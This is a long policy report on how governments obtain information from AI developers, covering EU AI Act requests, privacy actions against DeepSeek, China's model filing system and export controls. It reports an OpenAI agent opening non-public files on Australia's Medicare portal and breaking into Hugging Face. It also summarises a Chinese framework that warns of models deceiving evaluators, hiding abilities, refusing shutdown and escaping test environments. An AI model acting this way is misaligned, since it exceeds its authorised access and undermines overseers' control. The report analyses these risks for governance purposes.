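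#### Whether companies must reply

According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may make answering sound optional. In EU competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be liable for a false answer. The Mondaq note describes the same rules for AI systems (finished applications such as chatbots) that the AI Office supervises.

General-purpose models come under different articles. Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request for information as one ground for a fine, and Article 53 obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission. Euractiv also reports that companies are legally required to answer, but it describes a second request before any fine. A developer that ignored the August letter would therefore probably get a reminder before a penalty.

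The Reuters story puts the maximum fine at 7 percent of turnover. That figure seems to come from the Act's rules on banned practices, such as systems that manipulate people. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists those rules separately from the fines for model providers. The 3 percent limit in Article 101 applies to an unanswered request or missing documentation.

### Chinese developers and the code of practice

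Independent experts drafted the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to help companies comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus Elon Musk's company xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu were absent, as was the American company Meta. The code has not gained members since August 2025, when some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025) in Euronews.

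Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code, but signing changes how they prove compliance. Signatories can rely on the code as evidence, and the European Commission focuses on whether they follow it. Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission has to assess case by case.

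This makes Chinese developers harder to supervise, even if they are willing to cooperate. The code specifies what signatories should write down, but a developer that has not signed can choose its own format and level of detail, and the AI Office has to work out what is missing. The office would naturally ask for the rest through a formal request for information, so the August requests may matter more for Chinese companies than for American signatories that were already in regular contact with Brussels.

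### Developers and models beyond the Commission's reach

These powers all depend on the developer wanting something in Europe. A Chinese start-up with no assets or paying customers there has little to fear from a fine. Chinese law may also prevent a willing company from handing over some of the data.

Still, the Commission could fine such a company, or collect an unpaid fine, years later. It has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each new request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings suspend it. Once the fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and any action to enforce payment restarts that period. A start-up that hopes to sell in Europe by the early 2030s therefore has a reason to answer the Commission's requests now.

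A recall would not reach weights that people have already downloaded, and officials may not know who has copies. In the United States, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. European authorities probably face the same difficulty.

European companies that adapt these copies usually do not take on the Chinese developer's duties. The guidelines, which PYMNTS quotes, treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission tests by whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a third is nearly 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or about twice the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3. Hardly any company would use that much compute to adapt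 someone else's model.

Even a company that did so would have to document only its own changes, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. A cloud company that offers an unmodified Chinese model under the developer's name is probably not the provider either. So if the developer does not answer the Commission, nobody in Europe has to explain how it trained and tested the original model.

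The Act gives regulators the least information about models that never reach the EU market, because even the duty to notify the Commission covers only models that a developer plans to place there. A company in Beijing could keep a more capable model in-house and use it to generate training data for the one it sells in Europe. The Commission could then ask about the in-house model only through questions about how the company made the one it sells.

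### Hosts, app stores and business customers

Some of the companies between a Chinese developer and its European users have much more to lose in Europe than the developer does. Measures under Article 93 are addressed to providers, so the Commission would need other rules to act against a hosting company or an app store.

The EU can regulate the finished application. If a Chinese developer offers its own chatbot in the EU, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. According to the Mondaq note, the Office's powers over such systems include interviews and inspections of the provider's premises, although inspectors would need China's consent to visit an office there. If a European bank builds the chatbot on a Chinese model, a national authority normally supervises the chatbot, and the bank can tell the authority little about the model's training.

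The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms, provides for orders to hosting services and app stores to act against illegal content. Such an order could quickly remove an app from European phones. It is unclear whether a model counts as illegal content merely because its developer has not written the required documentation. Removal would also punish the developer without giving the Commission any new information about the model.

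Business customers are better placed to get information, because they can ask for documents before they buy. Article 53 requires providers to supply these documents, except for exempt open-source models. A customer that does not receive them can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A well-supported complaint can give the office grounds for a formal request.

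From December 2027, when the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment begin to apply, customers will have a stronger motive to ask developers about their models. Companies that provide systems for these uses will need to document them, which will be difficult if they know little about the underlying model.

This pressure depends on a commercial relationship. A manufacturer in Stuttgart that pays Alibaba for access to a hosted model can make the contract conditional on test results. If the manufacturer downloads free weights instead, it has no contract to withhold, and the open-source exemption may free the developer from having to give it any documentation.

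## What single governments learned from DeepSeek and OpenAI

National authorities began questioning DeepSeek roughly nineteen months before the Commission sent its first letters under the AI Act. They relied on privacy law, which can cover a foreign company once it offers a service to people in the country and handles their personal data. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its chatbot app topped Apple's US app store. Italy, South Korea and Berlin then each tried a different way to get answers from the company, which had no office on their territory.

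### Italy asks and blocks within two days

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies outside the Union that offer goods or services to people inside it. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek's service. It asked which personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. According to Christakis and Raj's *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), the Garante also asked what information DeepSeek used to train its AI and whether this included personal data scraped from the web.

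DeepSeek answered the next day. According to the order that followed, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies claimed that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

The Garante checked these claims on 30 January in ways that anyone with a phone could have. The app had indeed disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores, and the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. But the website still worked in Italy, and people who had already registered could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied.

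Most of what the Garante established about how DeepSeek handled data came from the company's own privacy policy, which was available only in English and disclosed that the data was stored in China. The Garante found that the policy did not give the legal basis for each use of the data, that DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU, and that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate with the authority in its reply. The same day, it ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

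Christakis and Raj report that the ban was still in force a year later. It made DeepSeek's position in Italy unlawful but didn't get the Garante's questions answered. DeepSeek had taken the app down before the ban, so the removal resulted from the letter of 28 January, not the ban.

The Garante had used the same approach on OpenAI in 2023, when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT. OpenAI rewrote its privacy notices and let users keep their data out of training, and the Garante lifted the block within weeks. The law and the regulator were the same in both cases, but OpenAI wanted to keep operating in Italy, while DeepSeek claimed it had never operated there.

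### South Korea inspects the app

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) emailed its questions to DeepSeek's headquarters on 31 January 2025 because the company had no representative in South Korea. The PIPC also sought DeepSeek's cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*.

The PIPC began its own analysis of the service without waiting for a reply. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that investigators detected the app silently contacting servers of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. An investigator can find such connections without the developer's help by running an app and recording its network traffic. The traffic does not show what happens to the data after it arrives.

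DeepSeek named an agent in South Korea on 10 February. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched worldwide, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). The PIPC recommended suspending the app while DeepSeek fixed the problems, and DeepSeek stopped new downloads on 15 February. Existing users could still use the app, and anyone could use the website, so the PIPC asked people not to enter personal information.

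This was much milder than Italy's ban. A PIPC official later stressed that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily and could decide when to resume them, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* reports.

#### What the inspection established

On 24 April, the PIPC published its finding that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies without telling the users or asking for their consent. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that three of the companies are in China and one is in the United States. One of the four, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, received the full text of what users typed into the chatbot, as well as information about their devices and networks.

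DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve the app's security and design, and that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance. The PIPC replied that none of this required sending whole prompts. DeepSeek had stopped sending them by 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

These findings came from company documents as well as technical checks. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, told reporters that DeepSeek had submitted documents about its overseas transfers during the inquiry. The PIPC had a specific question to ask because it had examined the network traffic, and the documents helped explain what the traffic was for.

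The PIPC also found that DeepSeek had trained its AI on public data, including material collected from the web, and on what users typed into the chatbot, without giving them a way to refuse. The inspection revealed security weaknesses, including poor access controls around development environments, which DeepSeek fixed during the inquiry. These findings came closer than those of any other privacy case to information that normally only a developer has, though the PIPC published categories of training data rather than a list of sources.

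Some of the answers relied on DeepSeek's own statements. Its privacy policy had mentioned collecting "keystroke patterns or rhythms", which can help identify a person by how they type. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had written this line before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data in any country. But South Korea's intelligence agency had announced in February that the app did collect typing patterns, as Christakis and Raj note. The published accounts do not explain why the two statements differ.

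Regulators have the same problem checking deletion. The PIPC told DeepSeek to destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, but Korean officials cannot search a server in Beijing for remaining copies. They could ask for a written report within 60 days and carry out follow-up checks, of which they planned at least two.

DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, which made them equivalent to a binding order under Korean law. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

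### Berlin turns to Apple and Google

A company with a main office in the EU usually deals with one lead privacy authority for the whole Union. DeepSeek had no such office, so each national authority could investigate it separately, as could Germany's state authorities.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to remove its app from German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. Those conditions are meant to keep the data as well protected abroad as in the EU. DeepSeek did not comply, and the commissioner, Meike Kamp, found its evidence about protection in China unconvincing. She objected that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data held by companies, and that foreign users have no effective legal remedy.

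Unlike the PIPC, Kamp's office announced no technical findings. Its press release relies on DeepSeek's own website to establish what data the service collects, and on the German-language app listing to show that DeepSeek was targeting users in Germany.

Kamp could have imposed a fine, but she decided against it because she could not have enforced it in China, according to Matussek's Bloomberg story *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*. On 27 June she instead used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act to notify Apple and Google that the DeepSeek app was illegal content.

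Article 16 lets anyone report content to a platform, which must review the report but decides for itself what to do. A report can make the platform liable for leaving illegal content up, but only if a careful operator could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That condition is easier to meet for a counterfeit handbag than for a dispute over international data transfers. Apple and Google left the app in their German stores, according to Christakis and Raj.

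Christakis also doubts the commissioner's legal argument. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities suggest that the transfer rules do not apply when a company abroad collects data directly from its users, because no intermediary in Europe has sent the data abroad. However, the commissioner's press release mentions "Chinese data processors", and passing data to them might still count as a transfer. Christakis agrees that DeepSeek probably had other duties under the GDPR. But if specialists disagree about which article applies, an app store has a good reason to wait for a court to rule.

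DeepSeek already had a representative in the EU by the time of the notices. Greece's data protection authority had ordered it on 21 May to appoint one, and a week later DeepSeek reported that it had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Greece got a quick result because it asked for one simple, inexpensive step. Yet a month after the appointment, Berlin still did not have the evidence it wanted. Prighter represents DeepSeek under privacy law, and this does not make it the company's authorised representative under the AI Act.

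### Why South Korea got more

The table compares DeepSeek's cooperation in South Korea and in the EU.

| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First formal questions | 31 January 2025 | 28 January 2025 (Italy) |
| Position on local law | Admitted that it had neglected it | Denied that it applied |
| Local representative | 10 February 2025 | 28 May 2025, after Greece's order |
| Privacy policy adapted to local law | 28 March 2025 | 14 February 2025 |
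| Way to refuse use of prompts for training | 17 March 2025 | None clearly offered by January 2026 |
| Status of the service | App back in stores on 28 April 2025 | Still banned in Italy in January 2026 |

Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference. The PIPC had a reputation for tough enforcement, having ordered the deletion of an AI model in a case about Kakao Pay, a Korean payments company. South Korea also tightened its rules on local representatives in April 2025. And DeepSeek may have cared more about the Korean market than about any one European country.

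The second reason is weak, because DeepSeek had appointed its agent and suspended its app two months before the rules changed. The threat of deletion also seems weaker against a company that has already publicly released its model's weights. The market explanation is plausible, although DeepSeek has not published the figures needed to test it.

The PIPC's approach may have mattered too. It offered to let DeepSeek back into the app stores if it made specific fixes, whereas Italy imposed its ban two days after its first letter. That can't be the full explanation, because Berlin waited seven weeks after its request without success. Christakis and Raj also point out that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was facing questions from a dozen countries at once. It may have left some of those questions unanswered because it had too few lawyers.

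They doubt that any of this slowed DeepSeek's growth outside the West. Downloads of its models from the sharing platform Hugging Face rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release. But this figure is poor evidence about the privacy measures, which targeted the app and its handling of data, not the weights. A company in Milan that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers doesn't have to send any prompts to China, so the Garante's order does not stop it.

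### From personal data to model safety

All three authorities were enforcing privacy law. They asked about prompts, servers, children's accounts and consent. They did not ask whether R1 could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or what DeepSeek had tested before releasing it. Even South Korea's inspection, the most successful of the three, produced no results from tests for dangerous capabilities and no information about unreleased models.

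South Korea has since adopted a law that goes further. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires some foreign AI companies with no address or office in the country to appoint a representative there and report the appointment to the science ministry. A company is covered if it meets any one of these thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year;
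- revenue of 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The representative submits the developer's safety documents to the ministry. It also handles requests to determine whether a product counts as "high-impact" AI, a category for sensitive uses such as healthcare and hiring. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the developer as responsible.

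It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has appointed a representative under this Act. The agent DeepSeek named in February 2025 was for privacy law. The AI Basic Act requires a separate appointment, although the same firm could presumably do both jobs. DeepSeek publishes neither its revenue nor its number of Korean users, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it crosses a threshold. Alibaba's revenue is far above the first threshold, but the duty would not apply if the company's business in South Korea counts as a local office.

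The ministry might not learn much even if DeepSeek appointed a representative in Seoul. The Act's duty to assess and reduce risks, and to report the results, applies only to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in California. Chinese models have probably not reached that threshold, so South Korea could still have no right to see a risk assessment for DeepSeek's best model.

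The fine for failing to appoint a representative is also small, at up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company with no Korean assets, losing access to the Korean market is probably a greater concern, as it seems to have been for DeepSeek in 2025.

### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Australia's case in 2026 was almost the reverse of Italy's. The developer came forward with information, but no AI law required it to.

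On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident. Members of parliament questioned the company on 6 October.

OpenAI therefore took between ten days and nearly six weeks to tell the government about the incident after learning of it, depending on when in August it found out. By then, OpenAI had already gone at least six weeks without knowing about the incident. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the delay in telling the government. To learn of the incident sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely.

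#### What Australian law required

Australia has no law requiring AI developers to report an incident like this one. The nearest rule is the Privacy Act's data breach scheme. An organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and this is likely to cause serious harm. An organisation that suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it.

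The duty would fall on the government agency that held the Medicare files, and only if the files contained personal information. It would not fall on OpenAI, whose software was the intruder. The scheme is based on the assumption that intruders will not report themselves. That is reasonable for criminals, but it leaves a gap when the intruder is a company's software and the company finds out first, because the agency cannot start assessing a breach it does not know about.

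Other Australian laws might still apply to OpenAI. The Privacy Act limits how companies, including foreign ones that do business in Australia, may collect personal information. If the agent copied such information, the regulator could demand an explanation. Unauthorised access to restricted data is also a crime, but prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. That would be hard to prove if OpenAI's staff learned of the agent's actions only weeks later. Neither law required the company to report what the agent had done.

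Members of parliament could ask about the incident in public at the hearing on 6 October. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses who are in the country, but can do little to compel an executive in San Francisco to appear. OpenAI announced plans for a Sydney office in 2025, and a company with local staff and customers has good reason to cooperate without the threat of a summons. It is unclear whether a penalty or a new reporting duty will follow.

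#### The notice to the European Union

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reported the intrusion to the EU under the AI Act, which requires such reports without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to send a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

If Australia had applied the same deadline to the Medicare incident, its government would have heard from OpenAI by 5 September, and possibly in early August. It would have heard slightly sooner than it did if OpenAI found out at the end of August, and more than a month sooner if OpenAI found out at the beginning of the month.

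The European rule's greater advantage is that the Commission can follow up a first report with its formal powers under the Act. Australia had no comparable AI law, so its government could ask for the agent's logs but had to rely on OpenAI to share them voluntarily or on the narrower powers of its privacy regulator and police.

American state law would probably not have filled the gap. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may not cover opening files on a health portal, and California would have had no duty to pass a report on to the Australian government.

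### A rule, a local office and a willing developer

Italy had a law that clearly covered DeepSeek's service, and its regulator used it within days, but it learned almost nothing beyond what the company had already published. Australia had no such law, yet it learned of an event inside an American company's systems. On the evidence of these two cases alone, the developer's willingness to cooperate matters more than the law.

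But a company's willingness to cooperate depends partly on the rule. OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 because Italy had blocked it, and DeepSeek repaired its app in South Korea because it had to address the PIPC's findings before the app could return to the app stores. Each company wanted access to the market, and each regulator could specify what the company had to do to get it. Australia was also a market for OpenAI's products, but it had not set out in advance what it expected to be told or when.

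A local office seems to help less than either of these. South Korea got its results through an appointed agent, before DeepSeek had any known office there. In Australia, OpenAI's local business may have made the company more responsive, but the government still did not hear the news before 10 September.

Australia would have been in a much weaker position if the agent in the Medicare portal had run on a Chinese open-weight model. Christakis and Raj record that Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, but the ban applies to what officials install and cannot stop someone else's agent from reaching a government website. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have been running the agent. DeepSeek would probably not have known about the intrusion, so it could not have reported it, even if it had been willing to and a strict law had required it.

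## China's filing system and its limits on passing information abroad

China's regulators receive more information about Chinese AI models than foreign governments do, because a company must file with them before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. The regulators publish very little of this information. Chinese law also restricts what a developer may give to foreign authorities, and in October 2026 the government proposed tighter controls on exporting the models themselves.

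### From application to filing number

Chinese officials call the system *beian*, which means placing something on record. It began in 2022 with algorithms that recommend content and has since expanded to generative AI, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* by Pi, Li and Singh (2026). The system has two overlapping filings, one for a service and its effects on users and one for the large model behind it. The written rules require filing only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, but in practice the requirement applies to every AI service open to the Chinese public, including services developed abroad.

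The process works roughly as follows:

1. The company gives its business licence, a letter of commitment and the identity of the employee responsible for the algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.
2. It assesses its own security using a CAC template. The templates differ by type of algorithm, and those for generative AI emphasise national security, misinformation and harmful outputs.
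3. It describes the product, including how users reach each function, how many people use it each month and how it protects minors.
4. For a large model, it adds its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it uses to test the model.
5. Officials from the local CAC office discuss the large model with the company and test it, which can take several rounds. Pi and his co-authors found no explicit legal basis for this step.
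6. If the CAC approves the filing, it issues a number. Some app stores will not list a new app without one.

A company that launches without filing risks fines and the removal of its service. Reviews of a new model usually take two to five months, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*, and the developer has to finish the model before applying. By contrast, the EU's duty to notify can apply during training.

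The review mostly covers what a model tells its users. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654, turns these goals into 31 categories of risk and sets numerical pass marks. For example, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

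A model could probably pass these tests without anyone measuring whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or can evade its developer's control. Chinese institutions do study such risks outside the filing system. Zhang and colleagues cite a November 2025 report in which a government-affiliated research institute evaluated fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. The institute was concerned, among other things, about how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code.

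It is also unclear how thoroughly the CAC checks what companies submit. Pi and colleagues, who worked from public documents and could not observe the reviews, doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed filings.

### What the public records show

The CAC periodically publishes lists of approved filings as Word documents. Each entry gives the name and type of the algorithm, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number. The self-assessment and the test results stay with the regulator.

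Outsiders can still learn something by analysing the entries together. Qian examined more than 6,000 records of generative AI filed up to November 2025 and found that private companies had filed most of the models. The giant state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom had filed three and five models respectively. Records of new services surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1, and records of new models surged after about six months. Given the time reviews take, Qian reads this as companies rushing to use DeepSeek's model or to compete with it.

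The records are much less useful for following a single developer. DeepSeek had only two entries in the register that Pi and colleagues examined, the first from June 2024. A Korean official who looked the company up when it released R1 in January 2025 would have found the June 2024 entry, which contained no information about the new model.

Qian found that this is typical, because the register lists families of models rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model, as do all the versions of Qwen. Yet the rules require companies to report changes to their filings within ten working days. Companies may be reporting new versions in updates that the CAC doesn't publish, or they may not consider a new version a reportable change. Qian's finding that only a few developers refiled for updates, all in 2022 and 2023, fits the second explanation better.

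China's filing system exists to monitor how AI affects public discourse and social stability in China, so a company does not have to file a model that only its own staff use. The system also excludes unreleased research, including military research, and services offered only abroad. If Alibaba used an unreleased model to write code or train its successor, foreign governments would not learn of it from the filings, and the CAC might not either.

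#### A comparison with Britain's register

Britain's register of algorithms is almost the reverse of China's. Government departments must publish a full description of the algorithms they use to make important decisions or deal with the public, and anyone can search the roughly eighty records online. But nobody checks the entries, and a department that fails to register a tool faces no penalty.

Pi and colleagues describe a tool that two English police forces developed to predict domestic abuse. Its record lists 46 risk factors, far more detail than any public Chinese entry contains. The record also included a promise of an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 the assessment had not appeared, and only other sources reported that the project was on hold.

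A foreign regulator would want the detail of the British records and the official review behind the Chinese ones, but neither register offers both. The comparison is limited because Britain's register covers the government's own tools, not how private developers such as Google DeepMind test their models.

### Binding rules and guidance on frontier risks

Chinese policy documents discuss severe risks from AI more openly than the filing requirements suggest. Most of these documents are guidance, however.

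| Document | Status | What it contains on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (August 2023) | Binding | Filing and a security assessment for public services |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (in force January 2026) | Binding | A general commitment to AI risk monitoring and oversight |
| Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents (in force November 2025) | Binding | Deadlines for reporting serious network incidents |
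| GB/T 45654 (April 2025) | Recommended standard, used as a benchmark for filings | 31 categories of risk, mainly about content and users' rights |
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Guidance | Ten types of incident and four levels of severity |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Loss of control, deception of evaluators, autonomous cyberattacks |

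The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI is addressed to the state and gives developers no specific test to run. The incident rules are more concrete and require most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours, compared with 15 days in California. But they were written for network security, so a model that broke into another company's servers could trigger a report, while one that deceived its testers in the laboratory probably would not.

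TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, drafted the governance framework under the CAC's guidance and published it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating it and hide its real abilities. It also describes reports of models that refused to shut down, and of models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

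These are many of the dangers that American and European disclosure rules address. But the framework does not oblige a developer to test for them, or to act once a model reaches a particular level of capability. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they assess a company, although it is not mandatory law. Since the CAC can refuse a filing, a Chinese developer may take such guidance more seriously than an American company would take a voluntary standard.

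Some of the guidance may become binding. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The same story reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

#### A proposal for frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require catastrophic-risk evaluations and frontier safety policies. In these policies, which are similar to the safety frameworks California requires, a developer commits in advance to which tests it will run, which results it will treat as dangerous, and which safeguards it will then add.

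They argue that this would fit China's existing laws. The emergency response law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Setting thresholds in advance would be part of prevention, and testing models against them at set intervals would be part of monitoring. A national emergency plan from February 2025 already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release.

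The proposal would let developers choose their own thresholds, so a company could set them too high to matter. Foreign governments would also learn little unless the policies and results were public. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not disclosed the evaluations. A mandate could give the CAC a reason to demand those evaluations while leaving everyone abroad with no right to read them.

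### Whether a developer may answer a foreign regulator

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the company can lose its business licence. The law sets no deadline for officials to decide on a request.

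The rule also does not define "law-enforcement body". In Chinese legal usage, the term includes administrative agencies that investigate and fine companies. The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general would therefore probably count if they formally requested test records stored in Hangzhou. It is less clear whether the rule covers CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which test models but do not punish developers. A cautious company might ask for approval before answering them too.

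Article 36 does not prevent a developer from publishing a system card, and it does not apply when a foreign institute downloads a model's weights and tests them. It also may not cover documents already outside China. For example, a developer that sent its technical documentation to its representative in Dublin when it entered the EU market might not need approval for the representative to show it to the AI Office. Chinese officials could still object that the developer had sent it there to get around the law.

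DeepSeek gave South Korea's privacy regulator documents about its data transfers in 2025, so the rule does not stop all cooperation. It is not publicly known whether the company asked for approval first.

The Chinese government has recently shown that it is willing to challenge European inquiries. On 19 August 2026, its justice ministry found that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities in an investigation of the online retailer JD.com, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. The investigation was about foreign subsidies, but the finding concerned how the EU gathers information across borders. The ministry issued it five days before the AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers.

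State-secrets law is a separate obstacle. It covers scientific and technological matters that the authorities have classified because disclosure could harm national security. Ordinary test results for a commercial chatbot are unlikely to qualify, but records of work for the military, or of weaknesses that a model found in government networks, might. A company may find it hard to tell what the law covers, and managers who misjudge this could face prosecution, so they have a strong reason to send too little.

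A Chinese developer could therefore face a European fine for refusing to answer and a Chinese penalty for answering. The AI Act has no exemption for companies whose home country forbids a reply. The European fine could be much larger, but the company's staff, offices and business licence are in China, so most developers would probably obey the Chinese government.

However, Article 36 requires approval for disclosure rather than banning it. The Chinese government could let developers answer a foreign AI regulator's questions if the two sides agreed on a procedure, as it eventually let American inspectors review audit papers.

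### Plans to review models and restrict exports

In July 2026, Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Huang and Li reported in the Wall Street Journal that officials were also considering a stricter review of models before release. If the review found sensitive technology, a developer might have to delay the release or keep the model from certain users, such as foreign entities.

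Regulators were partly reacting to the White House's temporary ban on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The talks were at an early stage, and no published rule for a stricter review seems to have followed. The October proposal to restrict exports is the main public result so far.

#### Which models the export list would cover

The draft covers 23 AI technologies, of which it would prohibit the export of six and require a licence for the other seventeen. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

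- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it meets the draft's definition of world-leading capability.

A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times describes the rule more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data" that are also very large or highly ranked. (Important data is information that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked.) The law firm treats training on such data as a separate ground for control. Its reading seems more reliable because the firm sets out the exceptions for important data and explains that they do not exempt a model from the other tests.

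The compute figure is the same as in California's law, and no Chinese model is known to have reached it. But Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max have at least 2 trillion parameters, according to the Bloomberg story, so China's export list would cover models that the American disclosure laws probably miss.

#### What foreign testers could still examine

The draft treats the same restricted model differently depending on how it leaves China.

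| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft | What outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not a technology export | Answers through the developer's service |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with automatic licensing available | Answers through the developer's service |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence | The full model, if the customer allows it |
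| New open-weight release | Export, with automatic licensing available | The full model |
| Lightweight version on a phone or computer | Not a technology export | The smaller version |

Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the proposal would not affect weights that people have downloaded. The commerce ministry promised that companies could essentially export open-source releases as soon as they had reported them, according to its answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). If it keeps that promise, foreign testers would lose little access.

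Under the part of the plan already in force, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since 16 October. They report the sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Chinese officials are thus building a record of the foreign customers that receive controlled models, and no foreign regulator has such a record.

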